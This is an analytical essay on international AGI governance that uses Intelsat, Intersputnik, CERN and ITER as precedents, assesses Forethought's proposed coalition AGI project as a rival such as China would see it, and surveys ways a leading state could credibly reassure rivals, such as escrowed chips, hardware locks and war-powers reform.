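Where a body meets can matter even when every member accepts it. The next session of the Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report. The United States issues the visas, and in 1988 it refused one to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak.

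Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. The Security Council put the weapons inspectors for Iraq on the UN payroll with a single resolution. Finding a voting system that satisfies both the leader and everyone else is much harder, because any rule that stops the majority from outvoting the leader gives the leader the control that the others fear.

UNSCOM depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, which left it open to infiltration, but without that help it would have found less of what Iraq was hiding. Inspectors looking for a secret AI project would probably need similar help, and the governments best able to provide it are the United States and China.

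## Whether an international AGI project could be credible as neutral

The United States now refuses to let international bodies govern AI, but in 1964 it put another strategic technology, communications satellites, under a joint organisation called Intelsat, although it could have built the system alone. Intelsat set up and ran the first global satellite communications network. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses it as the model for an international project to build AGI. Intelsat's history shows how differently America's partners and rivals can see the same body.

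### How Intelsat shared power among partners

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to work with other countries on a global satellite system. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia established Intelsat through interim agreements, with COMSAT as its manager. Votes depended on how much each country would use the system, estimated from telephone traffic, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States got 60.1 per cent, partly because long-distance calls to places like Hawaii and Guam counted towards its total. New members together could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

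The partners still had some influence. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points on top of the American votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. For decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but could not block them if those three sided with Washington. Members made most decisions unanimously.

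The European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted unfavourable terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, and everyone expected their position to improve as the American lead shrank. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, did improve it. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, ended COMSAT's control of management after a transition, and made it easier to set up regional systems. By 1996 the American share of the investment had fallen to 19 per cent, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

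The Europeans' early behaviour looked more like acquiescence than acceptance, since they pushed back once they were stronger. But they did so by negotiating inside the organisation, and most of them stayed in it for decades.

### The Soviet refusal and Intersputnik

Washington chose not to negotiate through the United Nations because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to demand one vote each. In June 1964, two months before the signing, American officials explained their plans to a Soviet delegation in Geneva. The Soviet delegates called the plan discriminatory, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. They objected that American control was based on telephone traffic and took little account of television, and that a committee could later impose harsh terms on countries too poor to join at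 once. The Americans answered that the pioneer of the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

If the Soviet Union had joined Intelsat in 1964, it would have had 0.5 per cent of the votes and the United States 61 per cent, according to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), a declassified memorandum. Moscow objected to this, and also thought that Intelsat's aim of a single global system was hostile to its own satellites. It also objected that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, which at the time left out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and communist China.

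Moscow had some reason to think Intelsat was directed against it. An official of NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, later testified that the United States had wanted Intelsat partly as a counterweight to Soviet dominance in space.

The Soviet Union proposed its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1967. Nine communist countries signed the final agreement in November 1971, when Intelsat had more than 80 members. Each Intersputnik member had one vote, which the CIA thought Moscow had chosen to appeal to other governments. The agency expected the equality to be "more apparent than real", because the headquarters were in Moscow and only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. The sponsors had presented their draft to a UN conference in August 1968, the month Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the sponsors.

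Intersputnik, a satellite organization that Moscow plainly ran, gave its members equal votes. In 1981 it charged 990 gold francs for the first ten minutes of television, while Intelsat charged 2,500, according to Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*. Equal votes and low prices did not persuade non-communist governments to join. In 1984 its 14 full members were all communist states, although several other governments, including Algeria and Iraq, used its satellites.

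### When rivals did join

The Soviet Union joined Inmarsat, a London-based organisation that provided satellite communications for ships, even though the United States had a large share. Inmarsat's founding treaty, the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1976), took effect in July 1979. Downing reports that the United States had a 23 per cent stake and the Soviet Union 14 per cent, the second largest. This gave Moscow a real say and left Washington without a majority. However, Moscow also had a large merchant fleet that needed the service, and governments negotiated the convention when relations between the superpowers were unusually good.

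Communist China joined Intelsat in August 1977, when the American share could still be as high as 40 per cent. Taiwan's government, which had signed as the Republic of China, had withdrawn the previous December, according to United Nations treaty records. Beijing declared the earlier signatures void when it joined. It did not yet have full diplomatic relations with Washington, but it gained a useful service and gave up little, because it had no communications satellite of its own until 1984.

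The Soviet Union took much longer to join Intelsat. It used Intelsat satellites for part of the emergency hotline between the superpowers, and in 1985 it discussed wider use of the network, but Intelsat's deputy director said there was "no talk about membership", according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Romania joined in 1990, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Poland in 1993, according to the list of parties to the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971). They joined under the 1971 agreement as the Cold War ended, when their relations with the West had changed more than the organisation had.

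Intelsat's partners accepted terms that its main rival refused, and a rival could accept similar terms when relations improved or when it needed the service. This supports the view that the leader's identity matters, but only for a response as mild as refusing to join. No one expected satellite telephone service to let the United States conquer the Soviet Union, so the possible loss (L in the earlier formula) was small, and an attack would have made no sense whoever was in charge.

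### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes how a similar organisation could build AGI and then superintelligence. Forethought presents the plan as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong. The plan's main idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest.

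The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments, including China's, could join later as ordinary members, and companies could invest. Taiwan makes most of the best chips but would not be a founder, because including it would make China less likely to join.

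| Who would own the project | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15% between them | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later investors | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These would include which company builds the AI, what goals and limits it must follow, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. However, the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal requires the agreement of two-thirds of the votes but not of the founders.

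This omission could matter because company shares carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, exactly two-thirds, which under the draft treaty would let it make even the major decisions alone.

Members would agree not to train any model above 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission. They would also accept checks to ensure that the models they did train could not do much AI research by themselves. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought wants this lead partly so that the project has room to slow down or pause at dangerous moments.

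Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. All the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights, divide the key among the founders and unlock the weights only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Both measures are meant to stop Washington from seizing the project once it had AGI.

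Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they could show that they had not trained large models without permission or attacked the project's members. They would get part of the profits, access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade.

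### Why Washington might agree

The United States would get money, researchers and a secure supply of chips from its partners. Forethought also lists threats that could push the United States to agree. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and allies could ban their citizens from working on American AI or build a rival project, as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Some countries might even threaten cyberattacks or air strikes if the United States went ahead alone. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe would then give it a reason to share control.

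These threats seem implausible today, as Forethought admits. They would become more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion, but Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction of an international project would be sharing the cost.

### How the project would look from Beijing

As designed, the project would not be neutral, because the United States would control most of its decisions. Forethought does not claim neutrality, and tells American readers that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI by creating a monopoly". Because Forethought states this aim openly, Chinese officials would not have to infer it.

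China could not change this by investing. Even if it bought all 23 points on sale, the founders would still have 67 per cent, just above two-thirds, and could outvote it on every question if they voted together. If China invested nothing but stayed in good standing, its free share would be about 0.9 per cent, assuming every country qualified. The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat when it would have had 0.5 per cent.

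Membership would also require China to give up far more than joining Intelsat did. In 1977 China had no communications satellites, whereas it now has dozens of AI developers close behind the American ones. They would have to stop their largest training runs or ask the project for permission. The same limits would apply if China stayed outside in good standing, and the founders would decide whether its standing was good. If it refused altogether, it would lose AI-related trade, and Beijing would probably regard that as an extension of American chip controls.

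The promise to renegotiate is also weaker than it was for Intelsat. Under the draft treaty, permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The Europeans could accept a delay in 1964 because everyone expected the American advantage to shrink. With AGI, the founders might be much stronger by the time talks began, and would then have little reason to make concessions. Setting a deadline in the treaty does not solve this problem, which is an example of Fearon's commitment problem.

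China might join even if it did not see the project as neutral. The project would offer profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips, and Beijing would have less choice if it became convinced that it could not catch up. Joining for these reasons would be acquiescence, and Beijing would have a reason to keep a secret programme.

### Why Forethought puts feasibility before neutrality

Forethought accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and so less likely to cause a race or a war. It prefers a democratic coalition mainly because it doubts that the United States would ever join a UN project. It ranks political feasibility above its other aims, which include a temporary monopoly on AGI and keeping superintelligence out of any one country's control. It thinks most of the benefit would come from having the monopoly and from stopping the leading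 country from becoming a dictatorship, which allies could do without China's help.

It also argues that a UN project would give more power to authoritarian governments and that Security Council vetoes could paralyse it. A few allies can also reach agreement quickly, before AGI arrives. Intelsat went from an act of Congress to a signed agreement in two years because the United States negotiated with a small group and postponed the hardest questions.

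This is a reasonable case for choosing the plan over an American government project. An American AGI project that must persuade five allies before deploying a model is less dangerous to everyone than one that can deploy without anyone else's agreement. But the plan's restraints mostly protect the founders from Washington. If the founders were united against China, as they might be in a crisis over Taiwan, none of the restraints would protect Beijing. The plan could therefore reduce the risk of an American dictatorship without much reducing the risk that China would try to sabotage the project.

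### Projects that include China from the start

An alternative is to model the project on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote in its council. CERN's convention requires it to avoid military work and publish its results, so a government that suspects it of secret research can read the papers. Even so, in 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other communist countries, including China, founded their own joint laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow. The two laboratories later worked together, but CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

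An AI project as open as CERN would give everyone whatever dangerous abilities its models had. If it kept its models secret, it would lose the main feature that makes CERN easy to trust. Another reason to copy Intelsat instead, according to Forethought, is that people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce, whereas CERN does basic science.

ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, is a closer precedent for including every major power. Its members are China, the United States, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. They make many of its parts so that each member learns the technology. Reagan and Gorbachev launched the idea in 1985, the members signed the agreement in 2006, and the project's 2024 plan was to begin research operations in 2034. Governments can tolerate this pace for fusion because none of them expects a rival to master it next year. A similarly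 slow AI project would have to hold back national programmes for years, or one of them would probably reach AGI first.

Sharing everything among the members would also give the American and Chinese armed forces the same models. That might be reassuring, since neither would be ahead. But each would have to trust the other not to improve its copy in secret, and countries outside the project would face two superpowers with the technology instead of one.

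Governments could also agree on rules without building anything together. Under the global convention that Forethought proposes, the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI passed certain capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems that an intelligence explosion would bring. The United States would not lose its present lead by pausing for a month, and China could see that Washington had gone first. However, Forethought is unsure whether governments could agree quickly enough or enforce what they agreed.

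Another Forethought note suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging uses such as forecasting. China would then have much less to give up. But it may not be technically possible to separate these abilities, and a model that can write excellent software already has some of the skills needed to improve AI.

| | Intelsat for AGI | A CERN-like project with China | A treaty limiting everyone's training |
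|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, since a few allies can start alone | Slowest, if ITER is a guide | Fast to propose, slow to enforce |
| Secrecy | Easier to keep from outsiders | Hard to keep from members' own spies | No joint model to protect, but inspectors would see national ones |
| Hardest agreement to get | China's, since it would have little say | America's, since it would give up its lead | Both, since each would open its laboratories |

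A treaty would need a neutral inspectorate rather than a neutral laboratory, so it would face the problems that UNSCOM and the IAEA had. But it would avoid creating one organisation that owned the most powerful AI.

### What a suspicious rival would check

A rival that distrusts the members of a joint project will judge it by the worst they could do together. Six features of the project's design matter most.

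**Votes and vetoes.** A veto would reassure Beijing more than any number of shares, because Beijing needs to stop harmful decisions more than it needs to make useful ones. But a full veto would let China stall the project while working on AI in secret, and Washington would expect it to do so. A veto over military use alone would cover most of what Beijing says it wants to protect and give it less room to obstruct. The project would still need a way to tell military from civilian use.

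**Location.** All the data centres in Forethought's plan would be in the United States or in countries allied or closely linked with it, so China would see every site as open to American pressure. A neutral host would look better, but few small countries have enough electricity. Switzerland uses about 6.5 gigawatts on average, so a five-gigawatt project would need about three-quarters as much power as the whole country. The members could instead put some of the data centres in China, so that Beijing would still have them if the project broke up. The Acheson-Lilienthal report's proposal to distribute nuclear plants among countries would have had a similar effect. But Washington would fear that China would seize the data centres there.

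**Custody of the weights and chips.** Cryptographers can divide a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it, but any five learn nothing about it. In the simplest version, which needs two holders, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the secret because countless lines pass through it, but two points determine the line. A version that needs six holders uses a more complicated curve, which any six points determine.

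The mathematics is reliable, but it protects the weights only while they are encrypted. Computers must decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls those computers may be able to copy them. China would also notice that the United States needed only five allies to unlock the model. Giving China a piece of the key would help only if the rules required that piece to unlock the model, which would in effect give China a veto.

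Shut-off switches have a similar weakness, since they don't affect a copy of the AI that someone has already moved. A Chinese switch would still let Beijing stop the project without attacking it, but the other members would worry that China might use the switch for blackmail. In a milder version, each member would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

**Staffing.** The contractors in Forethought's proposal would probably be the American companies that China already distrusts. According to *Soviet Space Cooperation*, Intelsat's deputy director said in 1985 that the Soviet Union would get no quota of jobs if it joined. A rival would want its own engineers inside a project that might change the balance of power, since they could report a secret military programme, but they could also steal the models. American export controls would be another obstacle, since they made it hard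 for Intelsat to get technical information even from friendly military programmes.

**Command of the system.** The draft treaty would forbid training an AI to be loyal to one country or one person, which addresses part of the problem. A rival would also want to know who could order the AI to design weapons, whether anyone recorded those orders, and what the members were doing outside the project. National armed forces ran their own satellites alongside Intelsat, and members could do the same with AI models below the training limit or with copies of the project's models.

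Beijing has to consider that Washington might seize a joint project's data centres. In the earlier example, the rival put the danger at 10 per cent for a joint body and 50 per cent for a hostile state. If it thought the hostile state might seize the joint body, its estimate would lie between the two. With the starting values, it would attack only if it put the chance of seizure above about 58 per cent. But a joint project with much larger training runs is more likely to gain a decisive advantage. If the chance of such an advantage rose from 30 to 50 per cent, the rival would attack at any estimated chance of seizure above 25 per cent.

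The project's size would therefore undo some of the reassurance its membership provided. A smaller project would frighten outsiders less, but it might not be far enough ahead to slow down safely.

### A body strong enough to rule

Suppose that governments solved all these problems and created a project that no state controlled. Its own power might then be what frightened them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone intending it:

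1. The project has to decide what rules its AI will follow, and its governing board will probably have the final word.
2. If there is a large intelligence explosion, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the board controls that too.
3. The project can then do things that no government could resist, such as building an army very quickly or disarming other countries without bloodshed.
4. It might hand power back, for example by giving the model to other governments, but only if it chose to.

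Forethought thinks this is less likely if a company is first, because the company's own government could take it over. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or cutting off its chip supply. A coalition's unity and resources would make its project effective but also harder to restrain, because it would have more military power and fewer opponents, and could control the whole chip supply chain.

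A rival that believed this would have reason to oppose any monopoly, including a truly neutral one. In the earlier example, when the rival's possible loss rose from 100 to 1,000, it attacked even the trusted joint body. Small members would also have reason to worry, since a body that needed nobody's help could ignore them.

Forethought sees the danger as a reason for governments to design the project carefully rather than avoid it. It wants several democracies in charge, temporary rules, and fixed voting shares, so that no country can gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital people. A footnote in the version of *Thoughts on AGI and world government* posted on the forum LessWrong illustrates the value of involving several governments. If each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses, and four would have to cooperate to seize the project,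 the chance that all four are willing is 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another, which is doubtful because political movements often spread between countries. If each additional leader had a 50 per cent chance of going along once the first had authoritarian impulses, the overall probability would be 2.5 per cent, about 16 times higher. The number of leaders who must cooperate also depends on the voting rules, and a country with 52 per cent of the votes needs no partners for ordinary decisions. The model also leaves out the possibility China would fear most, that fully democratic governments would agree to use their power against China.

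For countries outside the project, Forethought recommends large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It admits that the prospect of a world government makes these countries more likely to steal model weights, neglect safety or bomb data centres, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. China would therefore receive promises instead of the votes given to the founders, even though it would have more reason than the founders to doubt those promises.

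A national project would have the same difficulty. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a project run by the American government. She wants its leaders to plan how they would use a decisive advantage without violence and without ending their adversaries' sovereignty. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first.

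The objection is strongest against a monopoly that arrives suddenly. Forethought also considers a future in which progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. A joint project would then look much more like Intelsat, and disputes over its neutrality would concern trade and prestige. But the monopoly would also be less useful, since there would be less need for a pause during an intelligence explosion.

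If an intelligence explosion is likely, the fair comparison is between a joint monopoly and an American one. A joint body would need more governments to agree before it harmed China, but China would have less chance of stopping it once they did. A Chinese leader who trusted China's nuclear weapons to survive might prefer the joint body, because he could accept a stronger opponent that was less likely to attack. A leader who expected superintelligence to defeat those weapons might prefer that nobody had the monopoly, and would have more interest in a treaty that stopped everyone from developing superintelligence.

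## Measures a leading state could take to reassure its rivals

Without a neutral body or a treaty, the leader will be a single state or its companies. That state could still practise restraint by choosing not to use its advantage to threaten its rivals' survival, and it could try to convince them of its restraint. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do so. They argue that restraint is in its own interest, since a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won. They also point out that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, not to win a nuclear war.

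### Why a promise about future power is hard to believe

A leader makes its promise now but has to keep it when it is far stronger, and by then the penalty for breaking it may be too small to deter it. Patell and Guest call this form of the commitment problem the power shift problem. For example, a fine of several hundred billion dollars would hurt the United States today, but it might look trivial after AI had multiplied the American economy.

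The type shift problem adds the risk that the government will become more aggressive. An appendix to the paper calculates how much of this risk a rival should accept before attacking. Suppose the rival is sure that the leader is restrained today, that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if left alone, and that an attack would prevent this. The rival should attack if the chance that the leader turns aggressive exceeds the loss from attacking divided by the loss from being trampled. With the earlier starting values of 4 and 100 for these losses, it attacks if that chance is above 4 per cent. Few governments could convince a rival that the risk from their successors was that low.

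### Which costs make a promise believable

A government can promise restraint without meaning it, so theorists of signalling ask what it would have to give up or put at risk before others believed it. In an illustrative example, an aggressive leader would gain 100 by exploiting its lead, and a restrained one would gain nothing. Either would lose 50 in a preventive war. The rival cannot tell which kind of leader it faces.

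Suppose the leader spends 20 on a gesture of goodwill, such as a foreign aid programme. This is a sunk cost, because the money is gone whatever the leader does next. An aggressive leader would pay it and strike anyway, ending up with 80, so the rival learns nothing from the payment. A larger payment doesn't help. The aggressive leader would pay up to 150, which is its gain of 100 plus the 50 it saves by avoiding war. The restrained leader would pay no more than 50, because avoiding war is all it gets. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

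Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base, fall due later, but they also fail to reassure rivals because the leader pays them however it behaves. A leader ties its hands when it accepts a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. A reducible cost is more like a deposit, which the leader pays at once and gets back by keeping its promise.

| What the leader puts up | When it pays | Result if it exploits its lead | Result if it keeps its word | What an aggressive leader does |
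|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 20 | At once, whatever it does | 80 | −20 | Exploits |
| Instalments totalling 20 | Later, whatever it does | 80 | −20 | Exploits |
| Penalty of 20 | Only if it breaks its word | 80 | 0 | Exploits |
| Penalty of 120 | Only if it breaks its word | −20 | 0 | Keeps its word |
| Deposit of 120 | At once, with a refund for keeping its word | −20 | 0 | Keeps its word |

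A penalty or deposit deters the aggressive leader only if it is above 100. The rival still does not find out which type of leader it faces, because both types would accept the terms to avoid a war. But it no longer needs to know, which would suit a government that agrees with Rosato that intentions are unknowable. If the gain from dominance turned out to be 1,000, a penalty of 120 would not deter the aggressive leader.

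Patell and Guest find one case in which the two leaders would behave differently. An aggressive leader might prefer a war now to leaving its advantage unused and risking that rivals catch up. It would then refuse a large enough penalty. The rival would learn that the leader is aggressive, but this would give the rival a reason to attack.

The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is a loss of reputation. Patell and Guest cite Takei, who concluded from a survey experiment that this penalty can make assurances believable. They doubt it would be enough here, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Other governments punish a state that cheats in their later dealings with it, but a dominant state might not care.

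The calculation about type shift seems too pessimistic where a strong penalty exists. It assumes that a leader that turned aggressive would exploit its lead, but in the same model a penalty above 100 would hold it back. A new government would break the promise only if it valued dominance enough to outweigh the penalty, or if it could cancel the penalty. A rival should therefore care as much about how long a penalty will last as about how large it is.

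### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who both disputed Rosato's pessimism about intentions, had earlier explained how a state could show peaceful aims in an ordinary arms race. In the mid-1990s Glaser suggested that it could agree to limit arms, build weapons better suited to defence than to attack, or keep fewer weapons than it could afford. Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argued that a gesture builds trust if a peaceful state would risk making it but an aggressive one would not.

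Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions are the best-known example of successful reassurance. Under a treaty he signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States, and let American inspectors into its missile sites. A year later he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. It would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks from Europe.

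Western governments did not trust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at once. Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over. Their confidence in him grew later that year, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet army did not intervene.

Gorbachev's cuts worked better than a payment would have because a Soviet government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. In the illustration, he reduced the 100 that an aggressive leader could gain. The cuts were also hard to reverse quickly or secretly. If the hardliners who detained Gorbachev in August 1991 had succeeded in taking power, they would have needed many months to rebuild the disbanded divisions and send them west, and the buildup would have been visible by satellite.

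The precedent is imperfect because the Soviet economy was failing and Gorbachev needed the savings, whereas an AI leader would be growing richer. Before a 1990 treaty limited conventional weapons in Europe, the Soviet army also moved tens of thousands of them east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered.

Glaser's advice to build defensive weapons is harder to follow with AI, because the same model can find software flaws for defenders to fix or attackers to exploit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that traditional arms control would fail for this reason. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to keep government contracts and access to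 markets. If the cartel worked, a rival could count a leader's military systems much as NATO counted Soviet tanks, though it would still have to worry about civilian systems that armies could convert.

### Assurances, rules and laws that exist today

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be. The table shows how a rival could check each measure and how the leader could escape it.

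| Measure | What a rival could check | How the leader could back out |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic assurances | Whether officials repeat them and act on them | Replace the officials or change the message |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | The published text and the behaviour of public models | Retrain a private copy |
| Hardware limits | Chips that its inspectors can open and test | Use older chips or make new ones without the limits |
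| Limits on secret weapons programmes | The rules, but not the programmes | Waive the rules or move the work elsewhere |
| Stronger congressional war powers | The law and the votes | Call a strike defensive, covert or too small to count |
| Chips held abroad | Their number, location and condition | Seize them or buy replacements |

**Diplomacy.** Private assurances are the weakest of these signals because a government gives up nothing by making them, and Trump's personal assurance to Xi also depends on both men staying in office. Regular talks are more useful than any one promise because they let a rival notice when a government's aims are changing, and let the leader find out whether its other measures are reassuring rivals. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. The leader's pledge would matter most. Burdette and Demelash found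 that a state trying to keep a monopoly is more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one, so rivals would want to know that they could catch up safely.

**Model specifications.** Developers write documents, often called model specs, that describe how their AI should behave. The American government could have developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. Rivals could read the text and try to make public models break it. But they could not test the American military's copy, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to ignore its instructions.

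Washington could make it harder to hide a breach of a model's specification by limiting who may use the model without its safeguards, recording each time the safeguards are removed, and requiring a public process to change the specification. Research into making models follow their specifications would be a weaker signal, because developers want this and would pay for much of the research anyway.

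**Personnel.** A president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. This addresses a rival's doubts about who is in charge, but only while those officials remain in office.

**Secret weapons programmes.** The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in special access programmes. It can limit knowledge of some of them to the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each congressional committee. Congress could forbid this level of secrecy for weapons developed with AI, and the Pentagon could promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression. China would see the new rule but not the weapons, so it would be trusting members of Congress to object to any plan to use them aggressively against China.

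**War powers.** A 1973 law requires US presidents to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law, and the Trump administration held that it did not need approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. Patell and Guest suggest requiring presidents to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state.

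The wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A disarming strike that AI systems carried out in an afternoon might meet neither condition. A president could also avoid such a law through covert action. Presidents normally have to notify the intelligence committees before a covert action begins, but they can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress or delay it. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest a fixed deadline for notice and limits on how long the exceptions can last.

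The law is public, so a rival could follow any reform closely. But Congress has passed none of the reform bills of 2014, 2021 and 2023, and a Congress hostile to China might approve a strike.

### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee is an action that would make it very hard or impossible for the leader to trample anyone later. If every American AI system were unable to help with this, or reliably refused to, a rival would not need to trust American intentions.

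Patell and Guest describe several obstacles to building AI that refuses to design weapons. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and one that did might still make a scientific discovery that engineers could turn into a weapon. AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. Making a restriction that permanent would also be dangerous, because people might need to correct a mistake in it, or someone might use the same technique to lock in worse aims.

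The most developed version of the idea builds limits into the chips. One design puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof case, where it monitors everything the AI chip does and blocks forbidden uses. Another scatters thousands of tiny locks across the chip, each of which needs a valid licence to keep working. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that 10,000 such locks would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

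These designs are not ready. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build chips that count their own operations, and another four years to deploy them widely. If work started now, it would finish between about 2032 and 2035. He argues that no device could withstand a determined government forever, so the chips need only show evidence of tampering, the standard nuclear inspectors rely on.

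### Chips held abroad as a forfeit

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country that it has little control over. American companies would still use the chips over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

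A leader could leave its chips in a host country indefinitely, because it could keep using them remotely. If it instead deposited money that the host returned on an agreed date, an aggressive leader could wait for the refund and then strike. Losing the chips would also take away some of the computing power that made the leader dangerous, much as Gorbachev's tank cuts reduced the Soviet Union's ability to attack.

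It is harder to decide how large the deposit should be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If they needed as much power as H100s, a tenth of them would use about two gigawatts, nearly a third of Switzerland's average electricity consumption. Even a deposit that large might not deter a government that expected dominance to bring it enormous wealth. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the owner would have to keep replacing them. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

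A leader with overwhelming power might also take its chips back by force. The host could plan to destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on anyone else, so that the leader would have to strike the host and its other target at the same time. But the host would have to be willing to anger the strongest state in the world. Neither side could fully trust the host, which might side with the leader or hold the chips to ransom. An outsider might also destroy the chips, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed.

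### More speculative devices

Patell and Guest also consider weapons that work only in defence, which the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields. The locks on American nuclear weapons show that governments will accept technical limits on their arms, but those locks stop individuals from firing without authority and do not restrain the government. An active shield would have to detect whether an enemy had attacked, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disabled itself over a certain country would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its location. The rival would have to inspect these weapons, confirm that they made up most of the leader's arsenal, and check that nobody was building others without the limits.

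Another device would punish the leader automatically, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which let any member start a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and Russia and China could not veto it. But the snapback punished a much weaker country, and other states had to enforce it. A device aimed at the AI leader would depend entirely on machinery that the leader could reach. Washington would also fear that an enemy could fake a first strike to shut down its data centres. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such devices today, and are not sure that it should.

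### What a rival could verify

To trust an American guarantee, a rival would have to know that the AI systems it can see are harmless and that there are no hidden ones. New chips are the easiest part to check, because few companies can make them and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. ASML alone supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors.

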